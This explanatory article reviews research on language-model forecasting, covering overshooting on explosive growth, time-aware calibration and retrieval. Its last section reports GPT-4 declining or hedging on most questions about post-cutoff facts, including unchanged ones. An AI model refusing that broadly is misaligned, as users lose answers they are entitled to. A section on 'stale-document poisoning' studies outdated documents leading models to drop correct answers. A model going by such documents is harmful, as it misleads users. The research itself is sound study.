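A small mistake about how quickly inflation returns to its average causes forecast errors that grow with distance before they fade. Suppose half of any deviation from the average survives each quarter, but a model uses a rate of 80 percent. When inflation is 10 points above its average, the correct forecast for a year later is 0.6 points above it, but the model's forecast is 4.1 points above it.

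How often the model's range contains the outcome depends on what else the model gets wrong. If its estimate of the overall variation in the series is correct, its 90 percent interval will cover only 72 percent of outcomes one quarter ahead and 84 percent four quarters ahead. If its estimate of the size of each new shock is correct, coverage will be 88 percent at one quarter and 96 percent at four, because the interval widens as if the shocks accumulate. Bini and colleagues asked only for single-number forecasts, so their results can't distinguish between these cases. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

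### Forecasts in a simulated world

Larger models did better on Bini's steady series. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that larger models did worse on series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse.

ForecastBench-Sim uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players found cities and develop technologies. Computer players play until the program stops the game at a certain turn. A language model then reads a long report on the state of the game world and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilisation will have at seven later points. For each forecast, the model gives five values that the outcome should fall below 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers use these values to compute the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

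The outcomes can't be in any model's training data, and every model is given the same report. Time since the training cutoff therefore has no effect, and any change between the seven points comes from lead time.

The researchers ranked 28 models by capability and correlated this ranking with the ranking by CRPS. They measured capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest lead time and −0.42 at the longest, where the margin of error ran from −0.72 to −0.02.

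The reversal came from four quantities that can fall: money, territory, population and number of cities. More capable models did worse on these at the longest lead time. They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and on an overall score. Money contributed most to the reversal; in 91 percent of the simulated worlds, a civilisation's treasury fell by more than 40 percent from its peak. For territory, population and number of cities alone, the correlation was −0.26, which chance could explain.

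### Epidemics, straight lines and measles

A strategy game mixes many influences, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public health measure slows transmission, then peak and decline. They gave the models the first 60 days as plain numbers, without indicating what the numbers represented, and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

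A control series rose in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.61, so a sudden drop alone doesn't put more capable models at a disadvantage. An appendix to the paper instead describes this correlation as null, but neither version shows more capable models doing worse. When the drop was permanent, the correlation was higher, at +0.70.

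Exponential growth is much more dangerous because a forecaster can overshoot so far. A series that grows 10 percent a day would be nearly 500 million times as large after 210 days. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but a model given only the numbers has no information about that limit.

The next analysis used real data, again without labels. The table gives the correlations at long distances, with the paper's margins of error.

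| Series | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infections, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 (−0.78 to −0.19) |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 (−0.82 to −0.40) |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 (−0.82 to −0.25) |
| Measles, US states, 1928 to 1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 (−0.69 to −0.03) |
| Influenza, 10 US regions, five seasons | All distances pooled | +0.14 (not significant) |

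The researchers chose the first three cases because they already knew the trend had broken. Such cases can show that the failure happens, but not how often a user would encounter it.

The measles data are better in this respect because they cover every usable season before the vaccine, mild or severe, for a total of 1,339 series. Each series gives 12 weeks of cases, starting from the late-summer low. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, fell to zero at about eight weeks, and was −0.42 at 16 weeks. A model that looks better on next week's cases can therefore be the worse choice for forecasting next season's. But every series includes a peak and a decline, so the sample has no examples of growth that continues.

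For influenza, more capable models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the reversal would depend on explosive growth, not on whether the data concerned disease. They note that even the sharpest historical flu epidemics overshot by a factor of only about three. The recent flu data, with 27 models, are reasonable support for their prediction. A second test, on flu epidemics from 1919 to 1951, gave a correlation of +0.22, but it included only seven models, too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.4 from zero.

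The negative correlations don't depend on any one company's models. Both the game and measles correlations stayed negative when the researchers left out each of the seven developers in turn. The measles correlation was weakest, at about −0.2, without the three Mistral models. Keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened both correlations, to −0.68 for the game and −0.53 for measles at 16 weeks.

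### Where the extra width goes

More capable models gave wider distributions. Capability correlated with the distance between the lowest and highest of the five values at +0.73 in the game and +0.45 for measles. But these models widened their distributions in the wrong direction, raising the highest value to follow the growth while leaving the lowest roughly where less capable models put it.

Suppose cases are growing by about 20 percent a week, but the true rate could be anywhere from 15 to 25 percent. If growth continues for 16 weeks, cases will multiply by 9 to 36. The range is lopsided because growth compounds, so a forecaster should set a high upper end. But if the outbreak peaks in week eight, cases could be back where they started by week 16. The range of 9 to 36 leaves out this possibility because it only accounts for uncertainty about how fast cases grow.

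Merrill and colleagues scored each of the five values separately with the pinball loss, from which CRPS can be built, to find where the losses arose. For the 90th percentile, which the outcome should fall below 90 percent of the time, each unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit too high adds 0.1. In the game, more capable models did much better on this value at the shortest lead time (+0.78) and much worse at the longest (−0.57). Their performance on the lowest value hardly changed.

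An upper value that is too high adds little loss per unit of excess, but the excess has no limit. If 9,000 cases occur, the loss is 6,300 for an upper value of 2,000 and 99,100 for an upper value of 1,000,000.

The coverage figures complicate the finding that more capable models have worse upper tails. At the longest lead time in the game, outcomes fell below the models' 90 percent value only 61 percent of the time. For measles at 16 weeks, the figure was only 21 percent, so most outbreaks were larger than the models' upper limit. More capable models came closer to the correct 90 percent in both cases, so raising the upper tail improved coverage.

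Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse CRPS to the many ordinary cases in which the outcome stays near the middle of the forecast. This doesn't fit the measles data well, because only about 10 percent of outcomes fell below the models' median forecast at 16 weeks. It seems more likely that a minority of extreme overestimates dominates the averages. The average CRPS on measles was around 400 cases for the three Mistral models, but more than 100,000 for o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1. No US state had anywhere near that many cases in a week. A user of a more capable model may therefore get a better forecast in most seasons and an occasional absurd one.

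### Why one threshold isn't enough

On yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. The wording of the questions doesn't explain this result. For the four quantities that can fall, the researchers also turned the five-value forecasts into probabilities of exceeding one typical value. More capable models did better when these probabilities were scored by Brier score (a correlation of +0.50), but worse when the same forecasts were scored by CRPS (−0.51).

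An example shows how both can be true. Suppose half of outbreaks reach 2,000 cases and the other half stay at 200. A cautious forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of 200 cases and a 30 percent chance of 2,000. A bold forecaster gives 200 and 20,000 cases a 50 percent chance each.

| Forecaster | Brier score, "more than 1,000 cases?" | Brier score, "more than 10,000 cases?" | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
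| Cautious | 0.29 | 0 | 522 |
| Bold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4,950 |

The bold forecaster wins on the first question because it gives exactly the right probability of a large outbreak, and whether "large" means 2,000 cases or 20,000 doesn't affect the score. CRPS also scores the forecast at every threshold between 2,000 and 20,000, where the bold forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to an outbreak that large, which never happens.

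Adding a few more thresholds may not reveal the problem either. Merrill and colleagues tried nine for measles, ranging from low to high outcomes in the actual data, and more capable models did better at every one. The losses must therefore come from values above nearly all real outbreaks. The researchers recommend CRPS, a logarithmic score or a series of high thresholds, but the thresholds would work only if they went far beyond what usually occurs.

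Most forecasting tests for language models, including ForecastBench, use yes-or-no questions. A system could match superforecasters on these questions and still give a hospital a useless worst-case estimate.

CRPS isn't the right measure for every user. A health department that must decide whether to open an extra ward at 1,000 cases would do better with the bold forecaster. A department that orders supplies in proportion to the upper end of the forecast would waste most of its money if it relied on that forecaster.

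### Model size and post-training

More capable models differ from less capable ones in many ways, so the correlations can't show what causes the overshooting. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Each of the four models continued the same 100 artificial epidemics ten times. The table gives CRPS at 210 days, averaged after leaving out the top and bottom tenth of the series.

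| Version | Median series | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70 billion, after | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion, before | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion, after | 23,000 | $3.6\times10^{16}$ |

Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the forecast for the typical series but made forecasts at least ten times worse for 41 percent of series. In the larger model, that share was 63 percent, and the forecast for the typical series also got worse. None of these effects appeared in forecasts 16 days ahead. On series that rose in a straight line without a drop, all four versions scored between 5.8 and 7.3.

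The comparison is cleaner than the correlations, but the setting was unusual for the instruction-following versions. They received only a string of numbers, with no request or chat format, because the versions without post-training can't reliably follow instructions. Some of the apparent damage from post-training could come from this mismatch. Post-training also combines several kinds of training that Meta doesn't release separately, so the experiment can't show which one is responsible.

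### Telling the model what the numbers are

When people give a model a column of numbers, they usually say what the numbers represent. Naming the subject helped only in some cases.

| Series | Effect of naming the subject on the correlation |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Rose from −0.49 to +0.39 |
| House prices | Rose by 0.86, to above zero |
| Measles | Rose by 0.36 |
| Artificial epidemics | Rose by 0.24 |
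| Hyperinflation | No change |

Much of the two largest improvements may come from models recalling what happened. The COVID-19 prompt gave the country and the starting date, and the house-price prompt named the city and the index. Every model in the study was trained on text written long after the first COVID-19 waves and the housing crash of 2007, and more capable models probably recall more of that text. A forecaster facing a new epidemic could not recall its outcome.

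In a fairer test, the measles prompt said only that the numbers described a communicable disease, with no place or year. The correlation rose from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks and from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. General knowledge that epidemics end thus seems to remove much of the disadvantage at the longest distance. A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" reduced the effect for house prices but did little for COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

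Hyperinflation is the most puzzling case, because the models had the relevant information. When asked directly what was happening in each country at the time, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In a forecast for Brazil from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it gave that possibility almost no weight. It went back to following the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

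### Reasoning and growth that continues

Merrill and colleagues set most reasoning models to their lowest effort in the experiments with epidemics, prices and measles, but the evidence so far suggests that longer reasoning helps little at long distances. In the game, where models used their default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned and −0.42 among all 28, although 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion. Merrill and colleagues also reran three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks, but the overall correlations at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 0.03.

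None of the models could run code or look up how past outbreaks ended, though many deployed systems can do both. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra may behave differently.

The researchers didn't test series that keep growing fast. On such series a raised upper tail would be an advantage, and more capable models might well forecast better. Whether more capable models do worse on fast-growing series in general therefore depends on how often the growth breaks within the forecast period. Growth often continues through a period of a few weeks, but an epidemic or a price bubble has much more time to end within a year or more.

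## Adjusting confidence for elapsed time

A developer can correct a model's confidence without retraining the model. The correction for a remembered fact depends on how long facts of that kind usually last, while the correction for a forecast depends on how earlier forecasts made at similar distances from the training cutoff turned out. Retrieval can also shorten that distance, but only if the retrieved documents still apply.

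### Predicting how long a fact will last

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) corrected two question-answering systems that are older and much smaller than today's chat models. T5 answered without consulting any documents, while DPR searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Both had learned answers that were correct in 2018. The test used 322 questions with known answers for both 2018 and 2021, and the answers to 157 of them had changed between those years.

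A third model predicted how long each fact would stay true. It learned from Wikidata records and news phrases that mention a duration, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. About 65 percent of its predictions were within three years of the true duration, compared with 11 percent for always guessing the average.

Let $c$ be the system's original confidence, $D$ the fact's duration and $m$ the elapsed time. The corrected confidence is

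$$c' = c\times P(D\ge m).$$

Suppose a system is 80 percent confident in an answer, and the duration model gives a 50 percent chance that such a fact lasts at least three years. Three years after the cutoff, the corrected confidence is 40 percent. The formula assumes that an answer wrong at the cutoff doesn't become right later.

The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

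| Test | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 answers, no correction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 2021 answers, no correction | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| 2021, same discount for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| 2021, discount based on each fact's duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| 2021, zero confidence in every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The duration-based discount brought both systems back to roughly their 2018 calibration, removing the overconfidence they had developed since then. Both were already overconfident in 2018, and the discount did not correct that.

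The uniform discount lowered confidence by the same number of points for every answer and had the same total reduction as the duration-based discount. It achieved 63 percent of the duration-based discount's improvement for T5 and 88 percent for DPR, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence overall. With 322 questions, the remaining difference for DPR could be due to chance.

Zhang and Choi also tried a version that predicted a single duration and cut confidence to zero once that time had passed. Its ECE was 0.185 for T5 and 0.268 for DPR, slightly worse than the uniform discount. A single duration doesn't account for the chance that a fact will stop being true earlier or later than predicted, so this version leaves confidence too high before the predicted date and too low afterwards.

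A lower ECE didn't make T5's most confident answers reliable. The researchers chose a confidence threshold above which 55 percent of answers were right in 2018. In 2021, only 27 percent of T5's answers above that threshold were right without the correction, and 29 percent with it. For DPR, the correction raised the share from 22 to 44 percent. Anyone who wants only trustworthy answers would therefore need to set a new threshold after the correction.

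### Allowing for when the fact began

The formula compares the elapsed time with the whole duration of the fact, as if every fact began on the cutoff date. Suppose an official had served three years of a single, fixed four-year term when the training data ended. Eighteen months later she is out of office, but the formula leaves the model's confidence unchanged because her four-year term is longer than 18 months. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their system ignores start dates.

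If the fact had already lasted $s$ years at the cutoff, the correction should be

$$c' = c\times\frac{P(D>s+m)}{P(D>s)}.$$

For the official, $s+m$ is 4.5 years, so the corrected confidence is zero. If the start date is unknown, and facts of this kind begin at a steady rate, the fraction becomes an average over the possible start dates:

$$\frac{1}{E[D]}\int_m^\infty P(D>u)\,du.$$

The next table applies the three versions to a gap of 18 months. In the last row, half of new coaches have a hazard rate of 0.1 a year and the other half 0.9.

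| Fact | Original formula | Start date unknown | In force for three years at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with a fixed four-year term | 100% | 63% | 0% |
| Coach, constant hazard rate of 0.5 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Coach, hazard rate of 0.1 or 0.9 | 56% | 80% | 81% |

The start date makes no difference when the hazard rate is known and constant, because a coach's chance of leaving then doesn't depend on how long he has been in the job. For the mixed group, the original formula underestimates the chance that a coach will stay. Coaches with the low rate stay nine times as long on average, so they make up 90 percent of those in post on any given day, though only half of new appointments. A duration model trained on complete records would not account for this.

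One error by Zhang and Choi's system concerned the last volcanic eruption in Iceland. The 2018 answer was 2010, and the system predicted that it would stay true for about ten years. Confidence was still high in 2021 because the system counted only the three years since 2018. Counting from 2010 would have made an eruption by 2021 look likely, and one did occur that March. The dataset gives the answer before that eruption a duration of seven years, which implies another eruption around 2014. The remembered answer of 2010 may therefore have already been wrong in 2018, and no duration formula can detect that kind of error.

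A good correction accounts for both a fact's age and whether the process that changes the fact is still running. The system expected the episode count of the television series *Touching Evil* to change after about a year, but the series had ended, so the count was fixed.

A recent model can use a start date on its own. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an automated forecasting system, quotes OpenAI's o3 model on whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record on 20 August 2024. The model used the record's age of 14 years to estimate a weekly risk of about 0.13 percent. Over the 30 days before the resolution date, that risk implies a 99.4 percent chance of the record surviving, but the model answered 97 percent. The report treats this as hedging. Some extra doubt was reasonable, though, because the 30 days included the Paris Olympics, when a swimming record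 is more likely to fall than in an average month.

### Moving event forecasts towards the base rate

Most forecasts of events have no stored answer that might expire. Instead, the model's information gradually loses its relevance, and the forecast should move towards the base rate. One way to do this uses log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero at 50 percent and grow without limit as a probability approaches certainty. If $b$ is the base rate and $w$ the weight left on the model's forecast $p$, then

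$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=w\operatorname{logit}(p)+(1-w)\operatorname{logit}(b).$$

For example, if the base rate is 30 percent and the forecast is 90 percent, their log-odds are −0.85 and 2.20. With a weight of one half on the forecast after one year, the average is 0.67, or a probability of about 66 percent. If the weight halved again each further year, the forecast would fall to 48 percent after two years and 39 percent after three. The one-year halving time is invented, and the right one would differ between subjects.

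The choice of scale matters most for extreme forecasts. With the same base rate and weight, a forecast of 99.9 percent becomes 95 percent on the log-odds scale, but 65 percent if the two probabilities are averaged directly. The log-odds scale suits information that slowly becomes less precise, while the direct average suits a 50 percent chance that some event has made the old information worthless and left the forecaster with only the base rate.

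The base rate is hard to beat on difficult questions, and the Claude models tested by Li and colleagues beat it only narrowly. But it has to come from questions similar to the one being forecast. Moving forecasts towards 30 percent would make them less accurate if only 10 percent of such events happened.

### Which direction to correct

Past forecasts can show how large $w$ should be. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits

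$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=\alpha+\beta\operatorname{logit}(p)$$

to forecasts with known outcomes. A slope $\beta$ below 1 pulls forecasts together, and a slope above 1 pushes them towards 0 and 100 percent. The shrinkage formula is a special case with $\beta=w$ and $\alpha=(1-w)\operatorname{logit}(b)$. To make the correction depend on distance, one would let $\beta$ change with elapsed time and lead time.

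The direction of the adjustment has to be estimated, as market prices show. Le (2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*) fitted such slopes to prices from 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed to 1.32 more than a month before. The distant prices therefore needed to move away from 50 percent, and a rule that shrinks distant forecasts toward 50 percent would have made them worse.

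The subject also mattered. The table gives the adjusted value of a 90 percent Kalshi price, using only the slopes and omitting $\alpha$.

| Subject | Last hour | One to two days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Sports | 92% | 91% | 98% |
| Weather | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Entertainment | 86% | 86% | 89% |

Only some of these differences are reliable. Le estimates that about half the variation in the raw slopes is noise, because many trades concern the same event. The fitted pattern also predicted slopes poorly for subjects left out of the fit, so a correction learned on politics may not work for sports.

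Part of the stretching corrects for a discount in the prices of contracts that close far in the future, which arises because traders' money is tied up until then. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from contracts whose outcome is almost certain, and divides each price by it. If such a contract traded at 95 cents a year before closing, a price of 86 cents on another contract with a year left would imply a probability of about 91 percent. A model's forecast contains no such discount unless the model copied the market price.

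Making a language model's forecasts more extreme by a fixed factor can make them worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of averaged model forecasts by $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, because such models are said to hedge towards 50 percent. The Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. The same factor would turn 90 percent into 98 percent whether the event was a week or five years away.

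### Calibrators that take distance as an input

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) appear to have run the closest published test of a distance-dependent correction for language models, in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* For 4,974 resolved questions, they combined forecasts from four open models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Their main method gave each source of existing forecasts its own weights. They compared it with four methods that were more flexible and also took lead time as an input, expressed as log(1 + days).

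The flexible methods had Brier scores of 0.0730 to 0.0732, and the simpler method scored 0.0732, with no statistically significant differences. This is only weak evidence that lead time doesn't matter, because the flexible methods received other extra information along with lead time, and nobody tested removing lead time alone.

None of the four methods took elapsed time as an input, and the simplest could not have used lead time to shrink forecasts toward 50 percent. It added lead time as a separate term, which shifts the log-odds of every forecast at a given lead time by the same amount. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds makes a 90 percent forecast more cautious, at 77 percent, but makes a 10 percent forecast bolder, at 4 percent. Shrinkage requires a term that multiplies lead time by the forecast's log-odds. The method based on decision trees could learn such a combination, and the method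 that looked up similar past questions could approximate it.

A study that fits these slopes has to avoid splitting forecasts of the same question between the fitting data and the test data. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses Platt scaling on ForecastBench, with one slope for all nine sources of questions and a separate offset for each source. When it tests the correction on one forecast, the fitting data can include forecasts of the same question for other dates. The paper warns that its estimates may therefore be too optimistic. A calibrator with a term for distance would be especially prone to this problem, because it needs forecasts of each question at several distances.

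There will often be few resolved questions far from the training cutoff. Tiwari and colleagues have a useful method for small groups, which they apply to questions grouped by source. They give a group with $n$ resolved questions a weight of $n/(n+50)$ on its own estimate and put the remaining weight on the estimate for all groups. If a developer grouped questions by distance from the cutoff instead, a group's own estimate would get a weight of one half with 50 resolved questions and one sixth with 10.

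### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Platt scaling gives every 90 percent forecast the same correction, whatever the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Dai, Teehan and colleagues, some of whom also built Daily Oracle, trained a small language model that takes both the question and another model's forecast as input. This Beta-Bernoulli calibrator combines five beta distributions into one distribution over the event's possible probabilities, and the average of that distribution is the corrected forecast. They trained it on outcomes and human forecasts for Metaculus and Polymarket questions that resolved before April 2025.

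The next table shows results for Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions. The main test has 1,614 questions from the same two sites, resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The other has 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which the calibrators were not trained on. Isotonic regression replaces each forecast with the observed frequency for similar forecasts while keeping the forecasts in order.

| Correction | Main test, Brier score | Main test, ECE | Kalshi, Brier score | Kalshi, ECE |
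|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

In the main test, 83 percent of the events resolved no. Always forecasting 17 percent would have scored 0.141, so Platt scaling only made Qwen as accurate as that constant forecast. On Kalshi questions, both standard corrections made the model's forecasts worse, possibly because the base rate was different. Le found that about 38 percent of Kalshi contracts resolved yes, so a calibrator fitted to events that mostly resolved no would pull forecasts too low. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can distinguish between kinds of questions, which probably helped it here.

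Dai and colleagues name the missing time dimension as a limitation and suggest extending the calibrator to account for time and new evidence. The extended calibrator would have to move the distribution's average as well as widen it, because the forecast on a yes-or-no question depends only on the average. For example, beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both give a forecast of 60 percent, although the second is much wider. The human forecasts used in training could also bias an extended calibrator, because the forecasters had read the latest news, which a closed-book model has no access to.

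Another option is to train the forecasting model itself on resolved questions. Dai and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on 5,120 questions written from news articles, with a cutoff of 30 January 2025. Its ECE was 0.046 on the main test, as good as the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator's, but 0.159 on Kalshi, worse than before the extra training. A smaller model, OpenForecaster-8B, improved from 0.164 to 0.084 on the main test and from 0.116 to 0.093 on Kalshi. Dai and colleagues don't divide any of these results by distance from the cutoff, so a model that improved on average could still be overconfident on the most distant questions.

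Corrections of this kind don't always help numerical forecasts either. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, isotonic regression improved calibration at individual forecast steps in 62 percent of model-dataset combinations. A correction to yes-or-no forecasts also doesn't change the tails of a numerical forecast, and even naming the subject of a series didn't reliably fix the tails.

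### Starting from a newer forecast

A developer can also reduce the elapsed time by starting from a forecast that someone has made recently. Let $g$ be a current market or crowd forecast, $f$ the older model's forecast and $y$ the outcome. Tiwari and colleagues combine them as $g+\lambda(f-g)$ and show that the best weight is

$$\lambda=-\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}.$$

A model's forecast gets positive weight when combined with an outside forecast if the outside forecast tends to be too high when the model is below it and too low when the model is above it. So a model can help even if it is less accurate than the outside forecast. The four models could not search and had training cutoffs of December 2023 or June 2024, while the questions ran to the end of 2025. The best model's Brier score was 25 percent worse than that of the outside forecasts, but adding all four models improved those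 forecasts by 3.4 percent. The gain was similar on 1,173 later questions, but chance could explain it.

The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 for markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 for those with the most. If a market's forecast is 70 percent and the models' is 55 percent, the combined forecast is 67 percent with the first weight and just under 70 percent with the second. The weight should presumably also fall as a model gets older, since missing news would then account for more of the gap between its forecast and the market's. Tiwari and colleagues don't report the weight by elapsed time.

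Showing the models the market's forecast beforehand reduced the value of combining their forecasts with it by about half, because their forecasts moved closer to the market's and added less independent information. A developer who wants this correction should ask the old model for its forecast before showing it the market's.

### Documents that no longer apply

A retrieved document moves a forecast's starting point forward only if it contains newer information than the training data. If a model's effective cutoff for football is April 2026, an article from January 2025 leaves the starting point at April 2026.

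When Zhang and Choi replaced DPR's 2018 Wikipedia with a 2021 copy, DPR's accuracy on the 2021 answers rose only from 17.1 to 19.6 percent. The ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.370, a much smaller drop than the duration-based discount produced with the old copy. New documents help little if the system fails to find or use the relevant passage, and DPR was weak by current standards.

A system can also use predicted durations to decide when to search. In another test, the researchers used DPR with the 2021 copy when there was at least a 50 percent chance that T5's answer had changed, and kept T5's answer otherwise. The system searched for 46 percent of the questions and got 20.5 percent right, compared with 19.6 percent for searching every time. The gain is about three questions, but the result suggests that a system can skip many searches without losing accuracy.

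Newer models have the opposite problem of trusting documents too readily. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had been reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In one case, the US Supreme Court ended the long-standing practice of deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of the law. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then gave it a document that supported the old answer.

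An outdated document made a Llama model abandon 30 percent of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37 percent, even though the prompt didn't tell them to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the shares rose to 66 and 75 percent. Many systems that search for documents contain a similar instruction, because developers add search to override old knowledge. Stronger knowledge didn't prevent the problem, as GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document.

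The open models followed documents supporting the current answer in 97 to 100 percent of trials. They could use documents, but they were bad at judging whether a document still applied.

Ahmed and colleagues tested that judgement directly by showing models the same document with two different question dates, one before the rule changed and one after. With dates alone, the models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

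The large models could thus apply an expiry date but didn't infer one. This is reasonable up to a point, because you can't tell from a document's date whether anything has changed since. But a forecaster using a hazard rate would become less confident as the document got older. The models in the experiment had to choose between two answers, so the results don't show whether their confidence fell.

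Software can favour newer documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues gave models one current and two outdated documents, ranked by both relevance and date. Accurate dates reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top of the ranking. For rules and guidance, a record of what replaced what is more useful than a publication date.

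### When a model declines too often

A model can avoid stating outdated facts by refusing to answer, but it then also withholds facts that are still true. In 2023, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 their questions using a prompt that gave its cutoff as September 2021 and the date as 12 May 2023. By their count, it declined to answer 95 percent of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79 percent of those whose answers had not.

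The 79 percent overstates how often GPT-4 refused, because Zhang and Choi counted as a refusal any answer that mentioned the cutoff or real-time information. An answer that named the US president but warned that he might since have left office would count. Some of the answers that were stable until 2021 may also have changed by 2023. But if all 322 answers had changed at one constant rate, only about 31 percent would have changed in 20 months, so GPT-4 warned or refused far more often than facts changed. It also gave much the same warning for facts that change every year and facts that rarely change.

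The newest comparable figures come from Pęzik's team, which asked models about events. Even for events well within its training data, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29 percent of the questions. Each question concerned a single event, so the lower figure doesn't show that models have become less cautious. Nobody seems to have used a current model to repeat Zhang and Choi's comparison of changed and unchanged answers.

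A model should stop answering sooner when a mistake would do more harm. If a wrong answer does $k$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only while its confidence is above $k/(k+1)$. The table shows how long confidence takes to fall to that threshold for facts that were certainly true at the cutoff.

| Fact | Equal cost ($k=1$) | Error three times as costly | Error nine times as costly |
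|---|---|---|---|
| Coach, hazard rate 0.5 | 17 months | 7 months | 2.5 months |
| Club owner, hazard rate 0.03 | 23 years | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| State capital, hazard rate 0.001 | 693 years | 288 years | 105 years |

Twenty months after its cutoff, a model that refuses every question about the present would be right to refuse the one about the coach, even in the equal-cost column, but wrong in every column to refuse the ones about the club owner and the state capital. Even for the coach, a refusal is less useful than the old answer with its date and the chance that it still holds. "He was the coach in April 2026, and there is about an 80 percent chance that he still is" lets the user decide whether to check.
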